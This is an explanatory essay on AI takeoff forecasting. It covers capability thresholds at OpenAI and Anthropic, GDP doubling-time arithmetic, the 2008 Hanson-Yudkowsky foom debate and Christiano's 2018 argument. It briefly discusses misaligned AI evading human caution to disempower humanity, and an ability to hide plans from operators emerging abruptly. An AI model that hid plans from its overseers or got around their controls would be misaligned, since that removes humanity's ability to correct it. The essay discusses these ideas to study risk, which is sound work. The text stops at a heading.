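# Will large social and economic change come before AI crosses its critical capability thresholds?

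## Which thresholds, which changes, and how growth is counted

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to visibly transform the economy and daily life before any system reaches the abilities that matter most. Others expect those abilities to arrive while the world still looks ordinary. To illustrate the difference, suppose two worlds are each a year away from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In the first, world output has grown by 20% a year for eight years and has more than quadrupled. In the second, it has grown by 3% a year over the same period, roughly the usual pace, and is about a quarter higher. Offices and shops in the second world look much as they always have, and most people there would find it hard to believe that superintelligence was a year away.

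The order matters because visible change gives people warning, time and experience. In the 20% world, regulators have spent years dealing with AI that is powerful but not yet overwhelming, and engineers have seen their safety methods fail on systems that could do only limited damage. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues in its textbook that developers in such a world can repair a flawed safety method before AI becomes much more powerful, and that companies and governments have time to coordinate. In the 3% world, people would have to do most of this in the final year.

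### The thresholds

A critical capability threshold is a level of AI ability beyond which the stakes change sharply. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled humans. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, defines AGI more precisely. In the report, AI can "readily" perform a task if an organisation would profit from handing the task over and could, by making it a priority, finish the engineering and reorganisation within a year. AGI is then AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many working together.

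The word "could" is important because, if AGI meant AI that already did most of the world's office work, economic change would come before AGI by definition.

Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at practically all cognitive tasks. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* records a higher bar from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "strongly superintelligent" system must exceed the combined intellect of contemporary humanity by a vast margin. Davidson thinks AGI would supply an enormous workforce for AI research, so his best guess is that AI will reach his lower bar less than a year after AGI, unless humanity chooses to go slower. If he is right, an economy still growing at 3% when AGI arrives would have only months to change before superintelligence.

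Automated AI research is a threshold in its own right because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Companies have tried to define this threshold in numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and the safeguards each one requires. A model reaches the "Critical" level of self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3.

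Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, defines its threshold in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress, which would happen much earlier than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. One complaint in the forum essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* is that OpenAI's version allows about three years' worth of progress before anyone has to act, since seven months at five times the old pace equals 35 months of progress. Because their thresholds differ, the two companies could study the same model on the same day and disagree about whether AI research has crossed its threshold.

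OpenAI also sets narrower levels, for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattack. "High" means that a model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, for instance by meaningfully helping a novice make a known biological weapon. "Critical" means that it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For cyberattack, that includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI placed its model Astra at this level in *Path to Astra* in September 2026.

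These thresholds change over time. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its whole framework. By the end of November, OpenAI had proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that the industry share a set of thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

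Whether large economic change comes first can depend on the threshold. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post that accompanies his report, expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. Models can learn from a great deal of existing code, the work is mostly not physical, and AI researchers can adopt new tools without waiting for a regulator or a sales team. A company could therefore automate its research while most of its customers were still piloting AI. A forecaster can expect, without contradiction, that large economic change will come after the cyber threshold, at about the same time as automated research, and before superintelligence.

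Some writers distrust thresholds altogether. Tobias Baumann, whose view Barnett also records, expects AI to pass humans in some domains and not in others, so there would be no single moment when AI becomes "human-level". He would rather track the share of economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. If he is right, people will probably argue for years about whether AGI has arrived while the economy changes.

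### Four kinds of change

Pre-threshold change is large, visible change that AI causes before it crosses a critical threshold. It can show up in investment, output, work, or politics and public attention, and these need not change together.

Investment can run far ahead of the rest, because investors pay today for output they expect later. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) called it the largest such sale in history. A share sale by itself adds almost nothing to output, since it moves money from investors to a company. Output rises when the company spends the money on newly made chips and buildings, though by less than the headlines suggest. If companies raised their yearly spending on data centres from nothing to $1 trillion, in a world that produces $100 trillion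 a year, and nobody cut other spending to pay for it, output would rise once by 1%. It would keep rising only if the spending kept growing or the data centres made other work more productive.

Work can also change without output changing much. A law firm that uses software to draft contracts may hire fewer trainees and still serve the same clients. Trainees would notice the change, but it would barely show up in the national accounts.

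Political change requires even less, since legislators can respond to a forecast or an accident without waiting for 20% growth. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 Representative Greg Casar was promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to outlaw superintelligence permanently. On the same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for legal "speed limits" on self-improvement, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

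So the 3% world could have record investment and a bitter political fight over AI while its output stayed on the old trend. Whether that counts as "change first" depends on what the change is supposed to achieve. People who follow markets can take record investment as a warning, but it doesn't give anyone experience of living with capable AI. That experience comes from using AI at work, and new laws come from political attention. A forecast that "society will have changed by then" is hard to use until the forecaster specifies which of the four kinds of change they mean.

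### Capability, impact and the meanings of "takeoff"

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest influence to AI with overwhelming influence. Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how fast AI abilities improve, from impact takeoff, which is how fast their effects on the world grow. Deployment lag, the delay between a capability existing and its wide use, separates the two.

He guesses that AI's capabilities will grow faster than its deployment across the economy. He expects about three years to pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He tentatively thinks deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, if AI remains aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Inside AI research he expects almost no gap between capability and deployment, since the laboratories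 have strong reasons to use what they build.

If AI is not aligned, he expects the relation to reverse. Human caution would limit AI's impact only until AI systems found that they could get around it, and then the impact would arrive all at once. He put the chance at about 15% that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when systems first became able to disempower humanity, but warned that this estimate was especially shaky. That amount corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, whereas he expected AI to be capable of more than 60% by that point.

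Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the words "slow" and "fast", which writers apply to at least three separate properties.

In Barnett's summary, Bostrom classifies AI takeoffs by the calendar time between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. A takeoff is slow if this step takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days.

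Progress is discontinuous when a measured trend jumps by many years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Davidson counts a jump of more than ten years' worth as substantial. Takeoff can still be very quick without such a jump. Even assuming continuous progress, he gave about a 15% chance that the climb from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks would take less than a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

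The smooth path may even be quicker overall, which is why *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the word "slow". In Davidson's model, if the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, shortening the takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years. With a short takeoff, AI good enough to speed up research arrives later, so humans do more of the work alone.

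Finally, locality is about whether growth happens in one project that outstrips everybody else or across the whole economy. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2008. Locality may matter more than speed or continuity for whether large social and economic change comes before the capability thresholds, because a takeoff inside one company can leave no trace in world output until it is over. A smooth takeoff does not guarantee a warning either, since most large countries publish output figures every quarter, and a takeoff lasting nine months would be over after three releases.

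### Output and doubling times

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians count only final goods and services to avoid counting the same thing twice, so they include the loaf that a family buys but not the flour that the baker bought to make it. They count a new data centre as a final good, under investment. World output, also called gross world product, is the same total for the whole world.

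Growth in this debate means real growth, which excludes changes in prices. If bakers sell as many loaves as last year at prices 5% higher, the money value of their output has risen by 5%, but their real output is unchanged.

Forecasters often turn a growth rate into a doubling time. If output grows at a yearly rate g, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

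T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so that 3% is 0.03.

| Real growth per year | Years for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 |
| 5% | 14.2 |
| 9% | 8.0 |
| 19% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

The growth rates in the lower rows are further from ordinary experience than they may look. Davidson's rough calculation is that AI that automated 20% of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since the world produces about $100 trillion a year and pays about half of that to human labour. That would raise output by 10%. Spread over ten years of deployment, it would add about one percentage point to yearly growth, raising it from 3% to 4%. The calculation leaves out new products and faster research, which could add much more. Still, AI could take over a fifth of the world's cognitive work and leave growth nearer to 3% than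 to 20%, which is a problem for anyone who plans to use GDP as a warning sign. Davidson considered measuring takeoff as the time between 5% growth and 30% growth, but chose to count tasks instead, partly because capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks held output back.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed what became the standard test, based on doubling times. Under it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. That means four years of growth averaging about 19% a year before any year of 100% growth. The test doesn't work well if output never doubles within a year. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the view that growth will never go much above 30%, even with AGI.

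Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether output had ever broken the same pattern at any scale by doubling in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. He found two apparent cases, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled within four thousand years. The other case probably fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though records for that period are sparse.

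## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on growth and sudden takeoff

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about takeoff in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, along with guest chapters, the transcript of a live debate in 2011 and a technical paper by Yudkowsky. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it becomes far more capable than everything else.

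Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that the economy would then grow enormously faster. They disagreed about whether a single AI might go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky thought the leap would take weeks or hours. Hanson expected a transition shared by the whole world, but thought it might take only a few years, so neither expected a long economic run-up.

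### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson treats economic history as a sequence of growth modes. In each mode output doubles at a steady interval, and a short transition then leads to a mode with a much shorter interval. He gave these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008):

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
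| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

The foraging figure comes from population, which can stand in for output while most people live near subsistence. The human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over roughly two million years, a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings.

Hanson then asked what would happen if the next transition resembled the last two. Growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and he concluded that output would double every week to every month. His own figures imply slower growth, since dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 gives about three weeks, and by 60 gives about three months. The shorter times are closer to those in his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In the model he preferred there, industry has an underlying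 doubling time of only 6.3 years, and output in the next mode doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The forecast depends heavily on which curve Hanson fitted. A simpler model in the same paper allowed a next doubling time of anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing-list message, gave a range of one month to four years. Governments would have several budgets in which to respond to a four-year doubling, but most parliaments could not finish debating a two-week doubling before it was over.

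The preferred model combines an old sector x and a new sector y in the formula

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where the power a controls how abruptly the new sector takes over. At a = 1 the two sectors simply add up. A large a means that the new sector replaces the old one and the switch is sharp, while an a near zero means that each makes the other more valuable and the switch is slow. Hanson's fit gave 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming.

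This model has predicted growth poorly since then. Hanson estimated that industry's contribution would overtake the older sector's in 2020. At that point, the model's growth rate is the average of the two sectors' rates, or about 5.7% a year and rising. World output has kept growing at roughly 3%. Hanson warned that the model was worse at dating transitions than at estimating growth rates, but a late transition would not explain why growth slowed.

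### How much warning the transitions gave

Hanson wrote that each past transition to a new growth mode took much less time than the economy took to double under the old one. The transition to farming took a few thousand years, while the earlier doubling time was 250,000 years. The transition to industry took a few centuries, while the doubling time under farming was 900 years. The economy now doubles in 15 years, so by the same pattern the next transition should take much less time than that.

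In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson estimated that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, allowing for the faster starting pace, output would begin doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within another two years, it might have grown a million-fold. A transition like the one to farming would be even more sudden.

A takeoff in which every country and company took part could still be fast by the usual definition. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires output to double over four years before it doubles in one. Suppose growth is a steady 5% a year, then rises by the same factor each year, to 13.6%, 36.8% and 100%. Output would double in the final year, but it would have risen by only 71% over the four years before that.

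The early signs might also be too small to recognise. Hanson simulated a transition to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, with the first noticeable effect in 2041. In that year the growth rate rises by 6% of its previous value, for example from 5.0% to 5.3%. Statisticians would struggle to tell that from an ordinary good year. By 2047 the simulated economy has grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040.

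Watching individual industries might reveal a new growth mode earlier than watching GDP. Hanson pointed out that a new mode can grow at its own fast rate on a small scale well before it affects the total. The number of scientific journals, for example, was doubling about every 15 years from 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. But the faster the new mode grows, the less warning this gives. If a new sector worth $1 million grew alongside a $100 trillion economy and doubled every month, it would match the old economy in 27 months.

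All of this assumes that the modes are real. Open Philanthropy has published a rival reading in which growth accelerated more or less continuously, with each doubling tending to come sooner as the economy grew. Hanson had tried a smooth accelerating curve like this. Its average error was 10%, against 1.7% for his preferred model, and it predicted infinite output in 2004. But his preferred model used eight adjustable numbers to fit 54 data points. Only two of those points covered the foraging era before 10,000 BC, so the steady 250,000-year doubling time for that era is closer to an assumption than a finding. One contributor to the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had fitted such curves himself, thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to plain argument.

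### Why machines at human level would be enough

Besides extrapolating the next speed-up, Hanson gave an economic explanation for it. About two-thirds of income in rich countries pays for labour directly, so a technology that replaced human workers would relieve the economy's main shortage, which is labour. He thought the most likely technology was whole-brain emulation, meaning software that copies a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. A company could copy a trained emulation in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a human worker. Computing also gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows, and it would improve even faster once most workers ran on it.

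Hanson pictured the tasks in an economy as a landscape, where the highest ground is the work people do best compared with machines, and pictured machines as a rising sea. For centuries machines had taken over a few tasks at a time, and the displaced workers had mostly found that machines made the remaining human tasks more valuable. But if many tasks lay on a wide plateau just above the shore, a small further rise would flood them all. Hanson expected such a plateau with emulations, because a copy of a person can do nearly everything the person can.

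On this account, the economic explosion begins when machines reach roughly human level, the AGI threshold, so large changes in output would come before superintelligence but not before AGI. If AI instead overtakes people at different tasks in different decades, as Baumann expects, the change would be more gradual, and growth could start rising much earlier.

### Could one project outrun the world?

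Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The company plans to spend millions on rounds of mutual improvement, selling almost nothing until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. It would then suddenly expand and "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

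Hanson thought history contained one good test. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer, proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier than almost anyone, and he had skilled people working on the right kind of self-improvement loop. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that most of the small improvements come from a large community of builders and users.

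He also listed conditions that widen or narrow the lead of whoever wins a technological race. A winner gains more when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when early wins make later wins easier. It gains less when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they buy from one another. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson gave the example of Britain, which began the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe because the region's economies were closely connected. Western Europe as a whole pulled well ahead of outsiders. He predicted moderate inequality after the next transition and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

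Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this explained why Engelbart had failed where human brains had succeeded, since a better mouse did not give Engelbart a better brain for designing the next mouse.

Hanson described the development of emulations as a race between investors. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures. News of the first working emulation, however expensive to run, would attract enormous investment, and he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Selling emulations would then take further months or years, as regulators approved them and customers reorganised their work. Ten years earlier,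 his *Is a singularity just around the corner?* had explained the economics of such races: since nobody owns the right to pursue a promising idea, investors use up the extra profit in competing to be first.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, doubted that a one-year lead was small. He argued that a project with the first working emulation could scan its own best engineers, run many copies of them and have them develop better emulations. A year of that might produce far more progress than a year of ordinary research. If so, emulation, Hanson's favourite technology, could lead to the sudden local takeoff that he rejected.

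James Miller, an economist who also wrote a guest chapter, considered how investors and governments would act before emulations became cheap. The first emulation might run slowly on rented hardware worth billions of dollars and be useless as a worker. But anyone who knew that computing prices were falling would expect cheap emulations to follow, and he thought this expectation would change the world years before emulations dominated the economy. Governments might spend trillions racing to build them and take safety risks to win. In the 2008 debate, Miller came closest to predicting that large change would come before AI crossed its critical capability thresholds, though the change he described was in investment and politics, and his argument did not depend on output rising.

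### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden local rise

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was wrong to extrapolate from past economic growth, because that growth had depended on human engineers, whose brains had run at the same speed throughout. He saw little reason to expect the trend to continue after something much faster replaced those brains.

Yudkowsky's own history of the world is about optimisation, by which he means the ability to find rare, good designs among an enormous number of bad ones. Natural selection produced cats, for example, without being improved by them. Humans developed science and engineering, but their brains are still much the same as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls this a "protected" level because the process doing the improving is almost unaffected by its products. Occasionally an invention such as sexual reproduction or writing does improve the process a little, and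 optimisation speeds up.

An AI able to redesign itself would have no such protected level, since each improvement would also improve the designer. Yudkowsky compared this kind of AI with a series of pills from drug companies that each added five IQ points. With the pills, he could believe that the economy's doubling time would fall to about seven years. With an AI that rewrote its own code and thought millions of times faster than people, he saw no reason for the doubling time to stop at one month. He complained that Hanson's method gave the same forecast for both. Hanson replied that he expected different innovations to produce different growth rates, and that his estimate was an average over the possibilities for the next great innovation.

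Hanson's better reply was that if growth depends mainly on changes to the optimisation process, human culture should have produced a far larger jump than farming or industry did, yet the three look similar in size. He also found it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few early farmers could read and little of what anyone wrote helped them grow food. He said Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested, while economists had spent decades testing theirs. Even so, he gave a 25–50% chance that his own series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

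#### The reactor

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.999, after 10,000 rounds the reaction has shrunk to about 0.00005 of its starting size. If k is 1.001, it has grown about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% difference in k therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away. Similarly, an AI that fell slightly short of sustaining its own improvement might look harmless for years, and a modest advance could then start runaway improvement. Yudkowsky expected an AI's capability to stay flat below that threshold and grow explosively, or "FOOM", above it.

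The analogy explains how a smooth rise in ability can have abrupt results, but not how quickly those results arrive. At k = 1.001, the reaction takes 693 rounds to double. Rounds in a reactor last a small fraction of a second, but a round of AI research may involve a long experiment. Doubling would take just under two years if each round took a day, and 58 years if each took a month. A sudden takeoff needs either very short rounds or a k well above 1, and k must stay above 1 after the AI has made the easiest improvements.

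#### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky tried to put the question in economic terms in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", the 2013 paper at the end of the debate book. He identified the central issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment. A developer can get more thinking done with more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, and can use that thinking to improve the computers and algorithms. The return is how much extra thinking each round of improvement produces.

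A simple way to write this is to let A stand for an AI's ability and suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = Aᵖ

starting from A = 1. One unit of time is then how long the AI would need to double its ability if it never got faster at improving itself. With p = 0.5, each gain helps less than proportionally, and after five units the AI is about 12 times as capable as at the start. With p = 1 it is 148 times as capable. With p = 2 its ability would become infinite after one unit, which means that in reality it would keep accelerating until it ran into some physical limit.

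Critics of foom generally think that p is low, because good ideas get harder to find. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. He also cited the history of chess programs and computer chips, and compared chimpanzee and human brains. From this he concluded that better-designed minds beat bigger or faster ones, which beat more numerous ones. He did not claim to have measured the return. He proposed that each side write down the curves it believed in, so that people could check which ones were inconsistent with history.

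In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad argues that the case for rapid self-improvement still rests on growth assumptions without enough support. The evolutionary evidence does seem too weak to support them. It shows that better brains were not exponentially hard for evolution to reach, but those brains were not designing their successors. It doesn't show how much harder each further improvement becomes for an AI that has already made the easy ones.

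### The live debate and Hanson's later views

When Hanson and Yudkowsky met at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, they spent much of the time discussing what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky said it was architecture, or basic design. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the day from human-level AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important. Because a small team could find ten insights, he took seriously the possibility that "a brain in a box in a basement" would overtake humanity.

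Hanson argued that ability came mainly from content, meaning the knowledge and skills that people have accumulated since they first had language. He thought that if some humans were given better-designed brains and left alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had much more content to build on. After the debate he wrote that AI usually succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that future superintelligences would owe most of their ability to vast knowledge and computing power.

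This disagreement affects how much the public would see in advance. A company that needs vast amounts of data and computing has to raise money, buy hardware and probably sell products to pay for it. But a company that needs only ten insights could find them without anyone outside noticing.

Hanson later wrote a book about emulations, and he has kept the core of his position. In a 2024 debate, he argued that small parts of the world rarely outgrow the rest for long, and that the safest prediction was that the whole world would accelerate together. He most wanted to watch the share of jobs that machines could do more cheaply than people. He did not think it crazy that people might still be better at some jobs in 2100.

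That measure would miss a takeoff that starts in a laboratory, because there are so few AI researchers that automating all their work would barely change it. Hanson replied in 2024 that he would need a convincing theory of why something else was about to happen before he tracked anything else. So the two sides disagree about both what will happen and what would count as a warning.

### How the side predictions turned out

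Nobody has yet observed a foom or a new growth mode, but both men made smaller predictions in arguing for their conclusions. In about 2023, a forum reviewer scored them in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The reviewer chose predictions from the debate book on which strong evidence had since arrived, favouring those the men had made more than once. The reviewer then judged each prediction by asking which man's followers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years.

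| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, programmed AI or emulations? | AI | Emulations, slightly more likely | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
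| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without accumulated human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Hanson, on one reading |

The reviewer judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, but thought a reasonable person could call the result anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how they weighted the questions. The reviewer also admitted to skimming parts of the book and said they might have missed some predictions.

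The reviewer did not decide who was right about human knowledge because the evidence was mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view. But GPT-4, a far more general system, learned from a large share of what people have written.

Several commenters objected to the judgments in Hanson's favour. On whether AI systems can share knowledge, one pointed out that companies normally train each new language model from scratch, and that two finished models have no easy way to pool what they know. Others answered that engineers can average two models' weights, the numbers that encode what each has learned. That works if the models shared the early part of their training, which most rival companies' models did not. Developers can also train one model on another's answers. Hanson looks right that ideas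 and methods spread between projects, but there is much weaker evidence that finished AI systems can trade knowledge directly.

The commenters' figures on computing power support different conclusions depending on what one counts. One estimate is that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match a well-known image-recognition system by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2020, though commenters disagreed about whether that reflected a general gain. The price of computing fell by a smaller factor over the same period. But the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold, mainly because developers spent much more on it. One commenter argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers than with today's chips, which would favour Yudkowsky.

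Another objection was that the list left out Yudkowsky's best prediction. Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggests that he expected AI to need a lot of separate engineering for each skill, so a follower of his would have been astonished by a single simple design that could write essays, code and translations. The reviewer had looked for a clear statement from Yudkowsky that simple designs would generalise so widely and had not found one. A commenter who wanted to postpone most of the scoring thought it was already clear that Yudkowsky had been right about very general designs and short timelines, and that Hanson had been right about computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

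The predictions scored in Hanson's favor have more bearing on whether change comes first. A developer who needs 10,000 times as much computing has to find investors and customers long before reaching AGI, so a takeoff from an unnoticed basement project is much less likely than it seemed in 2008. Large, well-funded projects that sell to the public could still take off suddenly once their own systems took over the research. None of the scored predictions tests how fast AI would advance after that.

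## Christiano's 2018 case that heavy investment makes the change come first

Hanson expected the economy to surge once machines could do nearly everything people do, with little notice beforehand. Paul Christiano thought much of the surge would come earlier. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that someone would build AI slightly worse than the most capable systems before those systems existed, and that it would already transform the world. Scott Alexander treats him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on brain emulations or a theory of growth modes, so it applies directly to AI that companies train from data.

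Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would remake the world, but disagreed about the years before it. He expected incredibly powerful AI to emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". In the view he opposed, weaker AI systems would hardly matter compared with the first real AGI, and annual economic growth would jump from 3% to 3,000% without a period at 30%.

### The argument in four premises

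1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already be enormously valuable. It would bring growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the incredibly capable one.
3. People will see AGI coming and invest heavily in it.
4. In a field crowded with well-funded developers, somebody will already have found any cheap change that makes AI much more useful.

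If all four are true, AI becomes more useful through many costly steps, and the world is already changing quickly by the time the most capable systems arrive.

Christiano's argument requires a worse AI to be useful and to arrive well before a better one. Few people would dispute that the worse AI will come first, but it could come a year earlier or an hour earlier, and it might be as useless as a bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river. For his argument to work, AI has to be more like a car, since a slower car still gets people to work. He thought history mostly supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, because a bomb with too little fissile material produces no nuclear explosion.

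Heavy investment shortens the time that large improvements stay undiscovered. Suppose a cheap change in training would double an AI's usefulness. If only one small team were working on AI, it might miss the change for ten years, and usefulness would double suddenly when the team found it. If fifty companies were each spending billions, one would probably find it soon after it became possible, while AI was still weak. The remaining improvements would be expensive or small, and customers would have time to put each version to work before a much better one arrived.

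Heavy investment only smooths progress in what developers are trying to improve. An ability that nobody was aiming for, such as hiding plans from human operators, could still appear abruptly. A rapid rise in investment can also cause a jump, because a company that raises its training budget a hundredfold at once skips the systems it could have built in between. The argument therefore works best if the large increase in investment comes well before AGI. Anthropic's record share sale in 2026 is the kind of investment Christiano predicted, but it doesn't show whether any large gains that cost little remain.

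### Half the money, six months earlier

One argument for a sudden takeoff is that a company could train a powerful AI for months with no effect on the outside world, then start a huge number of copies at once. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, and the model earns nothing until it is ready to use.

Christiano replied that somebody else would have trained a slightly worse AI first. He reasoned that if a company can raise $X to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $X/2 to train an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world", because the investors would have earned enormous profits for six months. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated this passage.

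If X is $100 billion, investors must have had a good reason to pass up the $50 billion project. The smaller system might have been disappointing because the important abilities appear only above a certain training budget. Investors might not have known the smaller project's value until a surprising result that spring persuaded them to fund the larger one. Or the smaller system might have earned little in six months because its customers needed licences or new factories before they could use it.

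Even if none of these applies, the argument supports only six months of transformative AI, whereas Christiano forecast that output would double over four years. Covering four years means repeating the argument for systems costing $25 billion one year before the final system, about $6 billion two years before and about $400 million four years before. Each system would have to be nearly as valuable as the next. The $400 million system would have cost 1/256 as much as the final one, and the funding argument gives no particular reason to think it would noticeably raise world output.

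### His answers to the arguments for a jump

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have much in common, yet chimpanzees do almost no useful work and humans run a world economy. If AI goes through a chimpanzee stage, it might look economically worthless until shortly before it overtakes people.

Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting animals for usefulness. Evolution changes the qualities it selects for gradually, but other qualities can change very quickly as a side effect. AI developers will select for usefulness at every stage, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage should be far more useful than a chimpanzee. This answer only weakens the evidence against him. As Yudkowsky objected in 2021, the human case still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can bring an enormous range of new skills, and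 AI developers could find a change like that too.

Christiano doubted that a single missing insight would cause a jump in AI capability, as some people expect. He thought such jumps were historically uncommon, and that AI applications in particular had depended relatively little on key insights. He also doubted the jump that others expect when AI becomes universal, meaning able to learn to do anything given enough time. If universality is so valuable, he argued, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it early. The first universal AI would then be weak and improve from there.

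Christiano gave similar answers about deployment and self-improvement. AI in 2018 was slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so he expected the time needed to fall gradually in between. He also expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky's reactor analogy is a serious problem for this last argument, because the intermediate stage may be too short for anyone to build a business on it.

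### The test

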